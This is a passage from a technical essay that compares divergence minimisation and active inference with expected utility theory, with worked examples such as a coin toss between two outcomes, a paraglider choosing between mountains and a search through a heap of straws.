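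The fixed reward is hard to optimise because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a life. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a single life is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) seeks approximate solutions by planning during the life. Matching across lives is easier to compute because it is a convex problem over occupancies, and a policy that depends only on the current state and the time can achieve any distribution of states that a policy with memory can.

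## Divergence minimisation and expected utility theory

The reward hypothesis derives from expected utility theory, so the even split between two rooms is a problem for that theory too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks its options by the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. A divergence minimiser violates one of them. Whether this makes it irrational depends on what the entropy in its objective represents, which could be a preference for varied outcomes or the effort of choosing carefully.

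### Four axioms and a coin toss

The axioms concern *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Kuhn lists them as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. For any lotteries p, q and r:

- *Completeness*: the agent prefers p to q, prefers q to p, or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, then it likes p at least as much as r.
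- *Continuity*: if it prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- *Independence*: it likes p at least as much as q exactly when it likes a mixture of p with r at least as much as the same mixture of q with r.

A divergence minimiser gives every lottery a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive. The ranking is also continuous if the target gives every outcome some probability. (If the target rules an outcome out, even a one-in-a-million chance of it makes the divergence infinite, and no mixture containing it can equal a middling lottery.)

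Divergence minimisation violates the independence axiom when the target distribution is an even split between two outcomes, a and b. Getting either outcome for certain has a divergence of 0.693, so the agent is indifferent between them. By independence, it should then also be indifferent between b and a coin toss over the two. But the toss has a divergence of zero, so the agent strictly prefers it.

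An uneven target can even reverse a preference. With a target of 0.6 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, the agent prefers *a*, with a divergence of 0.511, to *b*, with a divergence of 0.916. Suppose the agent receives *a* if a fair coin lands heads, and must decide in advance what to take on tails. It now prefers *b*, because choosing *b* lowers the divergence to 0.020, while choosing *a* leaves it at 0.511.

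Independence is usually defended on the grounds that heads and tails never both happen, so once the coin has landed on tails, it seems strange for the agent's choice to depend on what it would have received on heads. The divergence minimiser's choice does depend on this, because its target concerns how probability is spread over both branches.

### Paying for the toss

Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, outlines a well-known argument that an agent who breaks the axioms of expected utility theory is disposed to make a series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off than it could have been.

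The coin seems to provide such a series. Suppose the agent adds any fee to its divergence, and a toss costs 0.5. Taking a for certain scores 0.693 and tossing scores 0.5, so the agent pays for the toss. If the toss yields a, keeping it for certain again scores 0.693, so the agent pays for another toss. After ten tosses it has paid 5 and holds a or b, either of which it could have had for free.

This agent makes a mistake that the joint divergence avoids. It compares its future with the original target, as if the first toss had never happened. Write x₁ for what it holds after the first round and x₂ for what it holds after the second. The rule that separated past from future inputs gives

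KL[p(x₁, x₂) ‖ τ(x₁, x₂)] = KL[p(x₁) ‖ τ(x₁)] + E KL[p(x₂ | x₁) ‖ τ(x₂ | x₁)]

After the first toss, the relevant target is therefore τ(x₂ | x₁). If the original target gives "a, then a" and "b, then b" a probability of one half each, an agent that holds "a" keeps it and pays nothing more. If the target gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of one quarter, the agent pays for a second toss. In both cases, the agent does what it planned from the start.

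So the agent can be consistent over time if it has a target over sequences and remembers what has happened. It will still give up as much as 0.693 for the first toss. Someone who cares only about outcomes would see this as a certain loss, but a parent with one treat and two children might willingly give up a little for a coin toss that gives each child an equal chance.

An expected utility theorist can accommodate the parent by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that "a after a fair toss" has a higher utility than "a by decision". This works less well for a divergence minimiser, which also prefers a 60:40 lottery to a 70:30 one, so the description of each outcome would have to include the odds that produced it. The theorist could then assign any utility to any lottery, and the independence axiom would no longer rule out any preferences.

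The parent wants the toss because it is fair. A target distribution doesn't supply a reason by itself, so the case for paying depends on where the target came from.

### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) makes the well-known argument that every expected utility maximiser can be seen as trying to make the world look like a particular model. This seems to remove the conflict by turning utility maximisation into a kind of matching.

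The argument uses efficient codes, which describe a state of probability p in −log₂ p bits, so likely states get short descriptions. If a model assigns high probability to there being a house on a certain plot, a finished house there has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one. Building the house therefore shortens the description of the world.

For a utility function u, Wentworth uses the exponential rule to define the model:

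M(x) = exp(α u(x)) / Z

In natural units, the description length of x is ln Z − α u(x). Minimising expected description length therefore maximises expected utility for any positive α.

The algebra is correct, but the expected description length is a cross-entropy, not a divergence. Suppose the model gives the house a probability of 7/8 and the lumber 1/8, so their descriptions take 0.193 and 3 bits:

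| Chance that the builder finishes | Expected description length | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.596 | 1 | 0.596 |
| 87.5% | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |

The description is shortest when the builder always finishes, but a builder who minimised the divergence would leave a pile of lumber one time in eight.

In the comments under the post, one reader pointed out that an agent with full control would put all the probability on the single best state. Another, mattmacdermott, showed that the objective is the preference term of Friston's expected free energy, without the information gain term.

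Wentworth does discuss the entropy. If the agent can't change it, minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising the divergence, and one can always hold it fixed by adding variables to the description of the world. In the even-split example, suppose a coin is tossed whatever the agent decides, and the description includes the result, with heads and tails equally likely under the model. An agent that always goes left and an agent that follows the coin now have the same entropy, ln 2, and the same divergence, ln 2, so the preference for the toss disappears. The construction does turn utility maximisation into divergence minimisation, but only because spreading the outcomes no longer lowers the divergence.

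Utilities without an upper limit pose a further difficulty, since a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Suppose each paperclip doubles a state's probability under the model. If the world can hold at most 10 paperclips, describing the state with 10 takes about 1 bit and describing the state with none takes about 11. If it can hold 100, the same two states take about 91 and 101 bits. With no limit, both lengths are infinite, but the difference is still 10 bits. Wentworth therefore leaves the distribution unnormalised and uses only the differences between description lengths. These differences are still well defined, but there is no longer a probability distribution for the world to match.

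### The subsumption thesis

Some proponents of active inference hold that it contains expected utility theory as a special case, a claim Kuhn calls the *subsumption thesis*. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". They also call it universal, meaning that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences.

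The universality claim comes from a short derivation. Da Costa and colleagues assume that the full course of events outside the agent, s, determines everything the agent senses and does. For every s in which the agent takes action a, it follows that P(s | a) = P(s) / P(a). The risk of the action is then

KL[P(s | a) ‖ P(s)] = −ln P(a)

The ambiguity is zero because s also determines the observations. The expected free energy of an action is therefore the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. For somebody who carries an umbrella on 80 per cent of days, the expected free energy is 0.223 for carrying it and 1.609 for leaving it at home.

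Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s) as the agent's preferences, but in this derivation it is the distribution of what actually happens, given how the agent tends to act. The equation holds for any agent, including both an expected utility maximiser and someone who always picks the worst option, so it can't show that active inference explains what utility theory explains.

The thesis has more content when a designer specifies the preferences in advance. Kuhn accepts that active inference can then maximise a plain reward, as it does in the zero-temperature limit, but objects that economists rarely use a plain reward. They apply a curved utility function to the reward to represent the agent's attitude to risk.

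The practice goes back to a puzzle about a coin game that pays 2 dollars if the first tails comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The expected payout is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. If the utility of x dollars is ln x, the game has an expected utility of 2 ln 2, the same as 4 dollars for certain. An agent whose utility function flattens like this is *risk-averse*, since it prefers receiving a lottery's average payout for certain to playing the lottery.

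### The paraglider

Kuhn tests the thesis with a paraglider who must choose between two mountains separated by a chasm. Climbing the first succeeds with probability 0.6 and leads to a flight from a height of 1 kilometre. Climbing the second succeeds with probability 0.4 and leads to a flight from 1.5 kilometres. If the paraglider fails on either path, they end up in the chasm, at height 0.

Both paths have an expected height of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.673. The entropies match because the probabilities are the same two numbers in a different order. If the target is proportional to the exponential of the height, the expected free energies are therefore equal, and an active inference agent is indifferent between the paths.

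An expected utility agent is also indifferent if its utility equals height, but not if its utility is a curved function of height. If utility is the square root of height, the first path has expected utility 0.6 and the second has 0.4 × 1.225 = 0.490, so a cautious paraglider takes the first. If utility is the square of height, the first path still has expected utility 0.6 but the second has 0.9, so a bold paraglider takes the second.

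An obvious reply in defence of active inference is to build the target from the curved utility instead of the height. The table gives the resulting scores and adds a third option that isn't in Kuhn's example, a guided climb that is certain to reach the top of the first mountain. Lower expected free energy is better.

| Option | Expected utility, square root | Expected free energy, target from height | Expected free energy, target from square root |
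|---|---|---|---|
| First mountain, 60% chance | 0.600 | 0.831 | 0.690 |
| Second mountain, 40% chance | 0.490 | 0.831 | 0.800 |
| First mountain, guided | 1.000 | 1.104 | 0.963 |

With the new target, the active inference agent also prefers the first path to the second, so the reply answers Kuhn's example. Kuhn anticipates this reply and notes that the two accounts agree in an MDP if active inference allows utilities to differ between agents, but doubts that this fits the physical outlook behind the theory. The doubt seems too strong, since two organisms can have different targets for physical reasons. But those reasons would have to explain the curve, and until they do, active inference takes its treatment of risk from utility theory.

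The guided climb raises a more serious problem. It ranks last under both targets, although it reaches the same summit as the first path without any danger of the chasm. The agent prefers the dangerous path because the danger adds 0.673 to the entropy, which outweighs the loss of 0.4 in utility. Sharpening the target removes the problem once β exceeds 0.673 / 0.4 = 1.68. Below that, the agent turns down a certain success for a gamble between the same success and a fall, a choice much harder to defend than a parent's coin toss.

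The entropy also raises the value of the coin game. The payout has an entropy of 2 ln 2, which happens to equal its expected logarithmic utility. An agent that adds the two, with β = 1, would value the game at 16 dollars instead of 4.

These results conflict with a claim by Da Costa and colleagues that active inference agents are risk-averse, meaning they avoid choices that can bring a large loss even when the average payoff is zero. Suppose the agent can see the states, and its log preferences rise by 1 for every dollar. An even chance of winning or losing 1,000 dollars then scores ln 2 better than a guaranteed payoff of zero, so the agent gambles. It would refuse only if its log preferences fell more for a loss than they rose for an equal gain, which is again a curved utility.

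Da Costa and colleagues object to adjusting rewards in this way. In their example, counting a loss of 1,000 as 1,001 would produce the cautious behaviour they want, but they ask why it shouldn't count as 1,005. They recommend using the true reward wherever there is one. Their worry about arbitrary numbers is reasonable, but it applies equally to the scale of the target.

### Entropy as the cost of choosing

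The entropy is easier to justify if it doesn't reflect what the agent wants. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a sign of limited computation. The agent has an ordinary utility function but can't examine every option.

Ortega and colleagues point out that subtracting a penalty for thinking from each option's utility creates a new maximisation problem, which is usually harder than the first. Solving it also takes thought, which would need its own penalty, and so on without end. In their account, the agent instead tries to maximise its utility and runs out of resources at a moment it can't predict. To an outside observer, it looks as if the agent had been trading utility against a penalty for thinking.

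A search through a heap of straws shows where the divergence comes from. One straw in a hundred is long and has a utility of 1, and the rest have a utility of 0. The agent draws straws at random, always keeps a long one, and keeps an ordinary one with probability exp(−α). A higher α makes it more demanding:

| α | Chance of ending with a long straw | Average number of straws examined |
|---|---|---|
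| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 60% | 60 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.6 |

In general, let Q be the distribution the agent draws from and U* the highest utility available. It accepts option x with probability exp(α(U(x) − U*)). If N is the average number of options it examines, it ends up choosing x with probability

P(x) = N Q(x) exp(α(U(x) − U*))

Take the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), average it under P and rearrange:

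E[U] − (1/α) KL(P ‖ Q) = U* − (1/α) ln N

No other choice of P makes the left side larger. So an agent that searches this way behaves as though it were maximising expected utility minus a penalty for departing from Q, and its randomness comes from stopping the search early. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, by Ortega and Braun (2012), gives a physical version, in which the decision-maker is a machine that changes state as it computes.

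This agent wouldn't give anything up for a coin toss between a and b. If it chooses evenly by default, choosing at random takes no effort. If it chooses a by default, it sticks with a. Its utilities satisfy all four axioms, and only its choices are noisy.

The logarithm is a debatable measure of effort. Ortega and colleagues derive it by requiring effort to add up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Narrowing to one option in ten, and then to one in ten of those, must take as much effort as finding one in a hundred directly. But the staged search takes about 10 + 10 = 20 draws, while the direct one takes 100. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, note that such a measure depends only on the distributions before and after deliberation, so it is the same for a fast algorithm and a slow one that reach the same choice probabilities.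 They call a universal measure "both a boon and a bane", because it applies to very different systems but may be uninformative about any one of them.

A negative α represents distrust instead of limited search. Ortega and colleagues use this to explain Ellsberg's experiment with two boxes of black and white balls, one with a known mix and one with an unknown mix. Most people bet on the known box whichever colour wins. No single belief about the unknown box can explain both bets, yet Savage, who formulated the theory these bets violate, chose the same way. Suppose the known box is half black and every mix in the other is equally likely. With α = −2 applied to the unknown mix, a bet on that box is worth 0.42 for either colour, compared with 0.5 for the known box.

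### From bounded rationality to active inference

Kuhn uses this cost to connect expected utility with active inference. Let q(s | a) be the forecast of the next state after action a, and q₀(s) a prior over states that is the same for every action. The bounded agent maximises

F(a) = E[U(s)] − (1/β) KL[q(s | a) ‖ q₀(s)]

This has the same form as the penalised objective for fine-tuning a language model. With the target P*(s) = q₀(s) exp(βU(s)) / Z, the same identity gives

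F(a) = (1/β) (ln Z − KL[q(s | a) ‖ P*(s)])

Z is the same for every action, so maximising F means minimising the divergence from P*. In an MDP, this divergence is the expected free energy.

The link requires the prior to be the same for every action. Kuhn starts with a prior q₀(s | a) that depends on the action, but later drops that dependence from the target. If the prior depends on the action, so does Z, and the last step fails. When the prior gives the true probabilities for each action, an accurate forecast has zero divergence from it, and F is just expected utility.

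With a common prior, the divergence penalty is hard to interpret as the effort of thinking. For the paraglider with a uniform prior, the guided climb has a divergence of ln 3 = 1.099 and the first risky path 0.426, yet booking a guide may take less thought than planning a dangerous ascent. The divergence here measures how far an action moves the world from its default, as it did for Todorov's controller.

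Gottwald and Braun apply the divergence penalty differently. In their example, a farmer observes the crop and decides how much to fertilise. Because the farmer controls only the choice of action, the terms for the weather and soil cancel, which leaves the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In the paraglider example, with utility equal to height, β = 1 and a uniform prior over the options, an agent with this objective chooses the guided climb 43 per cent of the time and each risky path 29 per cent of the time. At β = 10, it chooses the guided climb 96 per cent of the time. The active inference agent ranked the same climb last at β = 1.

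When the entropy term represents limited computation, it is the entropy of the agent's choices. Active inference also includes the entropy of the world's response, which more computation would not reduce. Bounded rationality therefore gives a good reason for part of the divergence objective, but the rest needs another justification.

When there are hidden states, Kuhn applies the same steps to states and observations together and arrives at the joint divergence J, which lacks the ambiguity term of the expected free energy. Kuhn calls the resulting behaviour slightly different, but leaving out this term can change what the agent chooses to observe, because the term gave it a reason to prefer an accurate thermometer to a random display.

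### Distributions and utilities as descriptions of agents

Hafner and colleagues give a more general reason to start from distributions. They argue that every system has a distribution, but some systems have no utility function for which they are optimal.

Read literally, the second half is false, because every system is optimal if all outcomes have the same utility. The claim should instead be about utility functions for which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. Any system that responds to its history in a fixed way has such a function, since one can give a utility of 1 to every history in which it acts as it does and 0 to the rest. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about objectives in general, that one can always be constructed for a given policy. A distribution is therefore more general only for systems that randomise, such as the agent that goes left half the time.

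Expected utility theory also has an advantage, because it can represent the unlimited paperclip utility, which has no normalised target. But Hafner and colleagues allow for this by accepting unnormalised targets.

Hafner and colleagues mainly use the generality of divergence minimisation to compare objectives, and it is useful for that. But a theory of agency also has to rule something out, and it rules out nothing if the target is copied from the behaviour. Keeping the target fixed while the situation changes solves this problem by giving predictions that can be tested. Suppose an agent with full control chooses outcomes a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its target is the same distribution. If c becomes impossible, the agent gets as close as it can to the target by keeping a and b in the ratio of five to three, so it should choose a 62.5 per cent of the time.

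Expected utility theory makes a weaker prediction here. An agent that mixes all three outcomes when it could have any of them must be indifferent among them, so any mixture of a and b is optimal. In other cases its prediction is stronger. If an agent always chooses a when it could have b, it should never prefer a lottery between them to getting a for certain, whereas a divergence minimiser might.

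The same test separates agents from things that merely have a distribution. An unheated room might be warm 30 per cent of the time. If someone leaves a window open, the figure falls to 10 per cent, and describing the room as a divergence minimiser then requires a new target. In a room with a thermostat, the heater runs longer, so the old target still fits.
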